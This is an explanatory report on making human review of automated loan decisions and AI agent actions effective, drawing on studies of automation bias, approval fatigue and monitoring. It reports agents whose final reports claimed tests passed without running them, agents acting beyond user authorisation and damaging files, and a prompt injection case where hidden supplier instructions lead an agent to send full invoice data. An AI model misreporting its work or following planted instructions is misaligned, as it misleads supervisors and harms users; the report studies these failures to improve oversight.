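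In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment that measured both acceptance and accuracy. They asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and were told truthfully that the two were equally accurate. The model was chosen by 66% of students when they had to accept the estimate unchanged. That share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust the estimate, and they also felt more confident in their predictions.

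The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. A reviewer is most valuable when the software makes a large mistake, but the students were less likely to adjust an estimate that was badly wrong than one that was slightly wrong. When they did adjust the badly wrong estimates, they tended to make smaller changes.

The participants were students making low-stakes predictions about strangers, so a loan officer with a full file might do better. The experiment also measured whether people would use a model, not whether applicants would accept its decisions. Still, the students' confidence rose as their accuracy fell, and the lender could be similarly overconfident in its own review process. Refusal letters stating that a loan officer reviewed the decision will reassure many applicants. That statement would be true whether the officers caught 90% of errors or 25%, so the lender should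 publish the catch rate and the false override rate with it.

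## Setting up review so that people really examine the output

If a seeded-error test shows that the lender's officers catch only 25% of errors, replacing them may not help, because new officers in the same job could do just as badly. The lender should first find out whether the job gives anyone a fair chance of catching an error.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The person needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. They need self-control, which people lose when they are too tired or bored to pay attention. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce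 the risk while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A loan officer who had twenty seconds and never saw the payslip is therefore not responsible for missing the error, even though they signed the file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, builds on these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It expects organisations as well as individual reviewers to meet them, and warns against making the reviewer a scapegoat when a system fails.

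The four conditions come from a philosophical argument, and an organisation could believe it meets them all while its reviewers miss most errors. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. The lender can use its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate to check whether review works, and the four conditions to decide where to look if it doesn't.

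The lender can check whether its officers have what they need: information that doesn't come from the system, enough time, the skill to decide a case themselves, the authority to change the result, and no reason to fear disagreeing.

An officer needs to see the payslip itself, because someone who reads only the software's summary can't tell whether the software misread it. According to Gaube and colleagues, reviewers must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The lender can take ten errors that its underwriters found and work out which of these steps failed in each. If the payslip was missing from the file, the lender needs to change the software. If it was there but four clicks away, a better screen layout may be enough. An officer who misunderstood a self-employed applicant's accounts needs training.

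The lender can test each officer's skill by giving them some files without a recommendation and comparing their decisions with those of its senior underwriters. An officer who does far worse than the software will struggle to tell which of its recommendations to reject.

Reviewers may have the authority to override a system in name only. EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could officially override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options". The lender can look for these by tracing its last twenty overrides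 and checking whether each applicant received the changed decision.

Staff may also have the authority to disagree but good reasons not to use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

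Small penalties for overriding can have a similar effect. If an override requires a ten-minute report and a confirmation takes one click, officers with a daily target will tend to confirm. Sterz and colleagues warn that having to justify overrides can discourage reviewers from making them, although feeling accountable can also make people more careful. The lender could ask for a short written reason for a random sample of decisions, including confirmations, and not count time spent on overrides against officers' daily targets.

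### The time available

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists time to assess outputs as a separate condition, alongside knowledge, authority and the practical ability to intervene. Time is the easiest of these conditions to check.

Reviewing 10,000 applications a month at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If the lender has two reviewers who can each spend 140 hours a month on this work, they have about 1.7 minutes per application. Giving every application six minutes would take eight reviewers. Two reviewers could spend six minutes on each of 2,800 applications, or 28% of the total.

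The six minutes are an assumption that the lender should replace with its own measurement. It could let officers work through seeded files with no time limit and record how long they take to find each error.

Checking everything in too little time is also unpleasant. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline cases. These were small workshops that didn't measure how many errors participants caught, but they suggest that reviewers who care about the job will start choosing what to check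 even if they are told to check everything, so the lender should make that choice deliberately.

Full review becomes harder to justify as software improves. An officer who spends six minutes on each file comes across an error every two hours on average if the error rate is 5%, and every ten hours if it is 1%. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep reviewers consistently attentive rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation might prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. For the lender, that would mean giving applicants worse recommendations, whereas seeded errors could keep staff attentive without harming anyone.

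### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

A popular remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers reach their own decision before they see the system's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing. The idea is that reviewers who have already studied the evidence will test their opinion against the recommendation instead of starting from it.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the study it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next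 ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of recordings to 58% in the last. Answering first did not help overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so these figures also show how often participants caught its errors. With 24 people in each group, the gap of 12.5 percentage points is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to 27. The trial therefore does not support answering first, but it is weak evidence that the method does harm.

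Among the participants who answered first, final answers got worse because people changed correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their ability to classify the sounds by themselves did not detectably decline. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI because they had heard it was 96% accurate.

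Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. The lender therefore shouldn't count on its officers to report that the software has deteriorated, and someone who sees the results of the monthly sample should do it instead.

The experiment exaggerated some difficulties of real work and left out others. Few systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so we can't tell from the results how people would have reacted to the wrong answers alone. Participants couldn't examine a patient, but they also weren't under the pressure of having other patients waiting.

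Sterz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that making people think about a case before deciding partly counters the influence of a recommendation, though people like such systems less. The face-matching experiment also had people answer first, and they caught most of the AI's errors and rarely overrode its correct answers. How well the method works may therefore depend on the task and on people's confidence in their own judgement.

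The heart-sound trial's weak point was that participants could abandon a correct answer without anyone else looking at the case. The lender could save each officer's first decision and send any disagreement with the software to a second officer, who isn't told which answer came from the software. If the first officers disagreed with 80% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones, the second officer would spend about 88 hours a month reviewing 875 files. The first officers would still need their 1,000 hours, so the lender could do this for only some applications.

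The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions and notes that two people who judge a case separately are less likely to influence each other. But each reviewer may leave the hard work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system in which two people shared formal responsibility for oversight.

### Explanations

An explanation of a recommendation may not help a reviewer catch errors, because it usually comes from the same system. If the software misread a payslip, its explanation may present the misread salary as fact. A language model's explanation may not even describe how the model reached its answer, because the model generates both as plausible text.

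*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations in a Harvard Business School experiment with 72 experts and 156 other volunteers. The participants screened 48 proposals submitted to a 2024 competition for ideas to make healthcare fairer. They worked without AI, with only GPT-4's recommendation on whether each proposal should pass, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

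Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they used AI. Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts. On subjective criteria, it made them follow the AI 12 percentage points more often than the recommendation alone did. Experts were no less susceptible than other evaluators.

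More agreement with the AI would be welcome if its advice were better than the evaluators' judgement. In a later account of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that evaluators with AI made better decisions than those without, but that adding the rationale didn't improve decisions further. They also found signs that the rationale led evaluators to reject more of the unusual proposals with high potential. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues found that written explanations also increased reliance on AI in a different task, without significantly improving accuracy.

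One kind of explanation, step-by-step reasoning, did better in a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

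Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a brief output. The reasoning therefore seems to have made them no better at rejecting bad advice. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The step-by-step format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong.

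The list of five diagnoses was a poor format for catching errors. When the top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed it 80% of the time. Listing alternatives is standard medical practice, but here it may have made the first choice look more carefully considered rather than inviting doubt.

People may also avoid an explanation that would make them uncomfortable. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system's predictions of default. The D^3 Institute at Harvard reports that people readily used the predictions but were much less eager to see the explanations when profit conflicted with fairness. A lender can't assume that officers will open an optional explanation when it might reveal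 discrimination.

A more useful explanation would point the officer to evidence that the software didn't produce. "The applicant's income is too low" encourages the officer to agree, but a link to the payslip line where the software found that income lets the officer check it in seconds. The lender should test any explanation with seeded errors, because officers may like an explanation that makes them catch fewer errors.

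### Training

Most training for reviewers covers how the system works and what its limits are, but this knowledge doesn't reliably protect them from convincing errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictional cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly gave some physicians correct suggestions and others a set that included serious, deliberate errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

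Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other recent work suggests physicians benefit more from AI when they have had AI-literacy training. But their overall benefit could increase even if they caught no more of the AI's errors.

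Training reviewers on a system's actual errors has better support. Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS both cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors during training were less prone to automation bias or better at spotting errors later. For the lender, this would mean having officers spend an afternoon reviewing fifty files that the software got wrong, including some whose errors previous officers missed.

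Airport screeners get this kind of practice routinely. EDPS describes a technique called Threat Image Projection, which adds images of fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments. The screener finds out immediately whether they caught or missed the item. Loan officers rarely get such feedback on real files, but the lender could provide it on some of its seeded files by telling the officer the correct answer straight after the decision. It should keep other seeded files secret, because once officers learn to recognise the training files, their results on those files will no longer reflect how well they review real ones.

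### Warnings about particular cases

An officer who is told only that the software is sometimes wrong doesn't know which file to doubt, but a warning on a particular file might help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of warning together in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious, deliberate errors in three of the cases.

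One group of physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physician's reasoning. The group that saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

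This is the most encouraging result for any of these remedies, but it doesn't show that the traffic light alone was responsible, since the same physicians also saw the general accuracy figure. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and three other models may easily spot an error added to a good answer but miss a natural one that they would have made too. The score measured the quality of the physicians' reasoning, so it can't be converted directly into a catch rate.

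For a lender, the equivalent would be a second model from another supplier, or simple checks such as whether the salary on the form matches the bank statement. These at least bring in some information from outside the system. The lender can measure these warnings as it measures its officers, by counting how many wrong recommendations they flag and how many correct ones. Officers will learn to ignore the warnings if too many correct recommendations are flagged. If many wrong ones are missed, officers could check unflagged recommendations less carefully than they would without a warning system.

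### Three ways to divide the work

Warnings can also determine which files the officers review. Suppose the lender's warning system flags 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. Each month it would flag 1,350 files, 400 with wrong recommendations and 950 with correct ones. About 30% of the flagged files would contain an error, compared with just over 1% of the rest. Reviewing the flagged files at six minutes each would take 135 hours, which the two reviewers can manage.

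The table compares three designs for officers who catch either 90% or 25% of errors and wrongly override 3% of correct recommendations. In the last row, officers decide the flagged files without ever seeing the recommendation, with an assumed error rate of 10%.

| Design | Officer hours a month | Errors left, good checkers (90%) | Errors left, poor checkers (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 500 | 500 |
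| Officers review every file | 1,000 | 335 | 660 |
| Officers review only flagged files | 135 | about 170 | about 430 |
| Officers decide flagged files alone, software decides the rest | 135 | 235 | 235 |

Reviewing only the flagged files leaves fewer errors than reviewing everything, even with good checkers, because officers see far fewer correct recommendations that they could wrongly overturn. The poor checkers, who added errors overall when they reviewed every file, now reduce them. These figures depend heavily on the invented warning system. If a lender's warnings were no better than chance, they would only shorten the officers' hours. The share of errors that officers catch may also change when nearly a third of their files contain one.

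Reviewing every case gives each applicant a chance that a person will notice a mistake before it takes effect, an advantage the table leaves out. That chance is small if the reviewer has only 1.7 minutes, and full review uses time that officers could have spent on doubtful cases.

Selective review misses errors in files that nobody flags. In the example, 100 wrong recommendations a month would go unreviewed, and they might mostly affect one group of applicants. The lender should therefore also review a random sample of unflagged files. A sample of 300 would take 30 hours to review and contain three or four errors on average, so a pattern would take several months to emerge. EDPS points out that checks made after a decision has taken effect may come too late for the person concerned, and don't help people outside the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the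 system's confidence is low, and including different groups in the sample.

Selecting cases for review works best when the system's weaknesses are predictable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* advises organisations to prefer AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, because people can then focus on the weak ones. A lender might learn, for instance, that its software handles salaried applicants well but often misjudges seasonal workers. It could then send every seasonal worker's application to a loan officer.

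Assigning each case wholly to a person or the software avoids automation bias, because the officer never sees a recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about most chest X-rays. However, neither the person nor the software can then correct the other. In the table, this design does better than selective review if the officers are poor checkers and worse if they are good ones. To find out how well its officers check, the lender can hide the recommendation on a random half of the flagged files for a month and have its underwriters judge the results.

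Sterz and colleagues describe a statistical method, called conformal prediction, for dividing cases between the system and a person. For each case, the system produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. The system decides if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses among them if there are several. On some tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely. It helps less with loans, since a loan officer who sees a set containing both "approve" and "refuse" learns only that the prediction is uncertain. The 95% is also an average over all cases, so the sets could contain the right answer much less often for a small group of applicants.

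The legal scholar Nicholson Price favours designing some medical AI to work with very little supervision from clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Such systems could serve places with too few specialists to check every result. Price wants regulators to test them under those conditions and experts to check random samples of their results once they are in use. This is more honest than approving a system on the assumption that experts will correct its mistakes when they don't have time to do so. A lender considering this approach would also need to check whether the law allows software to refuse a loan by itself.

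Whichever design it chooses, the lender should decide in advance when the software must stop deciding or recommending. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes setting thresholds at which the machine must defer to people. For example, the lender might plan to suspend automatic decisions if the error rate in a monthly sample exceeds 8%, and name the person who will suspend them. Otherwise, managers will have to choose a limit when they already have a backlog and a strong reason to pick a high one.

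### Keeping the ability to disagree

Reviewers who rarely decide cases themselves may lose the skill that review depends on. Sánchez describes Polish endoscopists who, after they began using AI, found adenomas about a fifth less often when they worked without it. The drop may have other causes, so it's a reason to monitor reviewers' skills but not a reliable estimate of how fast those skills decline.

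Selective review could make this problem worse. EDPS recalls a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves people with the tasks its designers couldn't automate. Loan officers who see only flagged files get little practice with ordinary ones. They may forget what a normal application looks like, and new officers may never learn. Yet they would have to take over all 10,000 applications if the software failed.

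The usual countermeasure to skill loss is regular practice without the system, as when pilots fly manually. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making an independent judgement before seeing the AI's answer may also preserve skill, which would be a reason to use the method even where it doesn't improve accuracy. Their trial didn't test this, and at only 40 recordings it was too short for skills to fade.

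The lender could have each of its two reviewers decide 100 randomly chosen applications a month without an AI recommendation. This would take 20 hours in total. Senior underwriters could check some of these decisions, which would give the reviewers feedback and show whether their unaided accuracy was falling. These unaided decisions, the flagged files and the random sample would together take 185 of the reviewers' 280 hours, leaving 95 for training, second opinions and applications that need more than six minutes.

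## Supervising AI agents that ask for many approvals

A loan officer who reviews a recommendation makes one decision about one file. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading a document, sending an email or running a command, and chooses each step based on the results so far. Suppose the lender uses an agent to chase missing paperwork. For each incomplete application, the agent works out what is missing, emails the applicant or employer, saves the reply and updates the record. If there are 500 incomplete applications a month and each takes 20 steps, the agent takes 10,000 steps a month. If every step needs approval, the agent's supervisor gets as many requests as the lender gets loan applications.

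Each request looks small, but one that seems harmless can complete a harmful sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instructions.

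Hossain and colleagues tested whether more informative requests would help by having 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps approved 33%. Those who were also told the combined effect of all the steps approved 24%, though this last improvement could be due to chance. The fullest screen raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 requests a month would take 92 hours, and the supervisor might still approve a quarter of the unsafe ones.

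A supervisor may also rely on an agent's own account of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs from thousands of real software-writing sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A report has to leave things out, but some also contained claims that the log didn't support. In one, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had not run any. The further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A supervisor therefore needs a log of the agent's actions that separate software records automatically.

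### What a 97% approval rate shows

People who answer many permission requests may stop paying close attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue. The best-known evidence concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97% and suggested many users were approving by reflex. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

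Like a low override rate, a high approval rate can't prove inattention, because most requests may be harmless. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests, while someone who refused 30 at random would approve 97% and probably miss all five dangerous ones. The rejected plans don't show whether developers were catching dangers either, because a developer may reject a plan that is safe but builds the feature in a way they don't like.

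Researchers can test whether reviewers catch dangerous requests by planting some that ought to be refused, as in a seeded-error test. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

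Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

This is strong evidence that people can approve a dangerous command without noticing it, but weaker evidence of how often developers do so at work, where their own files are at risk. The drop over a session fits approval fatigue, but testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed in other ways from those who had seen only a few. The published results also leave out how often testers refused harmless commands, which a complete test would measure. Anthropic used the findings to justify making automated checking the default for most individual and team customers. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption, so an independent replication would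 be valuable.

Some users deal with the prompts by switching them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

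### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, sometimes watched it work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely and put most of their effort into planning and into reviewing finished code, which they found hard to understand because they hadn't written it.

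To save time, the developers took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had done what its plan said, treated a passed test as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when it used a programming language or software library they didn't know, although that is when they are least able to check its work.

Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed in mid-2025 worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they had less reason to watch them than someone whose agent runs overnight.

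Larger surveys from 2026 suggest that light supervision is common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, even though reading the code won't reveal that the agent opened a file of passwords along the way. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Telling people about the risks may therefore do little to make them more careful.

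In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. Most said they took more care with requests to change or delete something. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's test suggests treating them with caution.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of agents causes much of this. Users must judge a fast stream of technical steps while pursuing their own goal. As the agent does more of the work, they get less practice at it and become worse at spotting mistakes. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training could produce agents that sound more confident and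 get even less scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays matter but won't solve the problem on their own, because people can trust an explanation too much and no screen can make up for exhaustion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives this some support. In its experiments, people missed errors in long lists of agent actions, and an improved display raised their confidence most when they were wrong. People adapted to search engines, but that may not show they will adapt to supervising agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions during a task.

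The argument about fatigue within a working session is convincing, since the testers' results support it. The long-term loss of skill is plausible but less certain, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis the paper doesn't test. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating supervisors, planting known errors, grouping related actions for review, and checking agents' summaries against their logs. The lender could try any of these, then measure whether its supervisors refuse more of the requests they should refuse.

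### Choosing what to approve

A supervisor can approve every step, approve a plan, approve only the irreversible actions, or check the results afterwards. The table shows each option for the paperwork agent, assuming that two of its 20 steps per application, sending an email and overwriting a record, are irreversible.

| What the supervisor examines | Items a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
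| Every step | 10,000 | Attention runs out, and harm may lie in a sequence of steps |
| A plan for each application | 500 | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Irreversible actions only | 1,000 | Someone must sort the actions correctly |
| Finished work | 500 | The harm has already happened |

Reviewing every step lets a person stop anything before it happens, but most of their attention goes to harmless requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of those seven.

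Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when the assistant asked. Rules save work only if people are willing to decide in advance instead of choosing "ask". It's unclear why this group approved more when asked, though having set some rules may have made them feel protected. Some of the seven actions were fairly innocent, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them wasn't always careless.

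Approving a plan lets the supervisor consider the whole task while it's still easy to change. The 39% rejection rate suggests that Claude Code's users engage with plans. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, so an approved plan is a poor record of what the agent did. Approval should cover only the actions in the plan, and the agent should have to ask again before doing anything else. Some products add a later check. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks users to approve its plan and then, separately, the finished code.

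Asking for approval only before irreversible actions can greatly reduce the number of requests. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, only 0.3% of actions matched a list of irreversible commands, or about one action for every five sessions. A person could review that few carefully. But the list covered only a few kinds of command, such as deleting whole folders, and other actions, such as emailing someone's bank statement, are just as hard to undo.

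*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone, but warns that the method depends on sorting them accurately. This can be difficult even for a short command. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The lender can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents work with drafts and trial runs, and move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. If the lender's database kept the old version of every record, agents could overwrite records without approval, and the supervisor would get 500 requests a month instead of 1,000.

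Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes avoids interruptions, but people miss errors that aren't obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. In 71 tasks, the code contained a fault but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the fault in just 28 of those tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they were confident that the code met all the requirements. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the fault (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), so time spent was a better sign than confidence that they had really reviewed the code.

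For the paperwork agent, it makes sense to combine three checks. A manager could approve one standard plan for all 500 applications, and a supervisor could approve each email before it goes out, with the attachment and recipient in view. Staff could examine a sample of the finished files. Nobody would individually approve the remaining steps, about 9,500 a month, all of which are reversible.

### Handing routine checks to another AI

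An automated checker could examine those steps. It doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test it caught far more than people did. The testers refused only six commands that the checker would have allowed, so making people approve every prompt as well would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. Another 110 would have got past both.

The checker did less well on harder cases. Anthropic had earlier tried it on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. If 10 of the lender's 10,000 steps were harmful and these rates applied, the checker would stop about eight of the harmful steps and block about 40 harmless ones. A supervisor who did no better than the testers would stop one or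 two of the harmful steps. A careful supervisor might do better than the checker, which Anthropic described as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their mode and may have used manual approval for riskier tasks. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode.

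Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the company. Their own monitor, which tracks where the contents of each file came from, detected 89% of 120 rule-breaking steps. When the monitor could also block steps, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%.

On this evidence, handing routine checks to another AI is better than asking a person to click through thousands of prompts. But people still have to decide what the agent may do and answer the requests that the checker refers to them. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. A referral should therefore state the action's consequence and the rule the action might break, so that the person has a basis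 for deciding. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

The checker needs testing too, and the lender can do this with a seeded-error test that plants harmful steps and similar-looking harmless ones in a test copy of the lender's systems. Staff should also read a sample of the logged actions that the checker allowed, though harmful steps may be too rare to appear in a few hundred. This requires a log, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

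## Meeting the legal tests for real human involvement

In the European Union, a lender can't simply let software refuse loans, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the lender's loan officers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Biber (2024) explains in *Between Humans and Machines* that an adviser to the EU's highest court read this as a general ban, which applies whether or not anyone invokes the right. The adviser also considered being refused credit serious enough to qualify.

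The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The lender could argue that it can't process 10,000 applications a month without automation, but that would be hard to defend if competitors of the same size use loan officers.

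Most organisations would rather avoid the ban on solely automated decisions than rely on an exception. Involving a person takes a decision outside the ban only if that person's review is good enough. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, under EU guidance, the involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The lender therefore could not avoid the ban by paying someone to click "confirm" 10,000 times a month.

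### When a score is the decision

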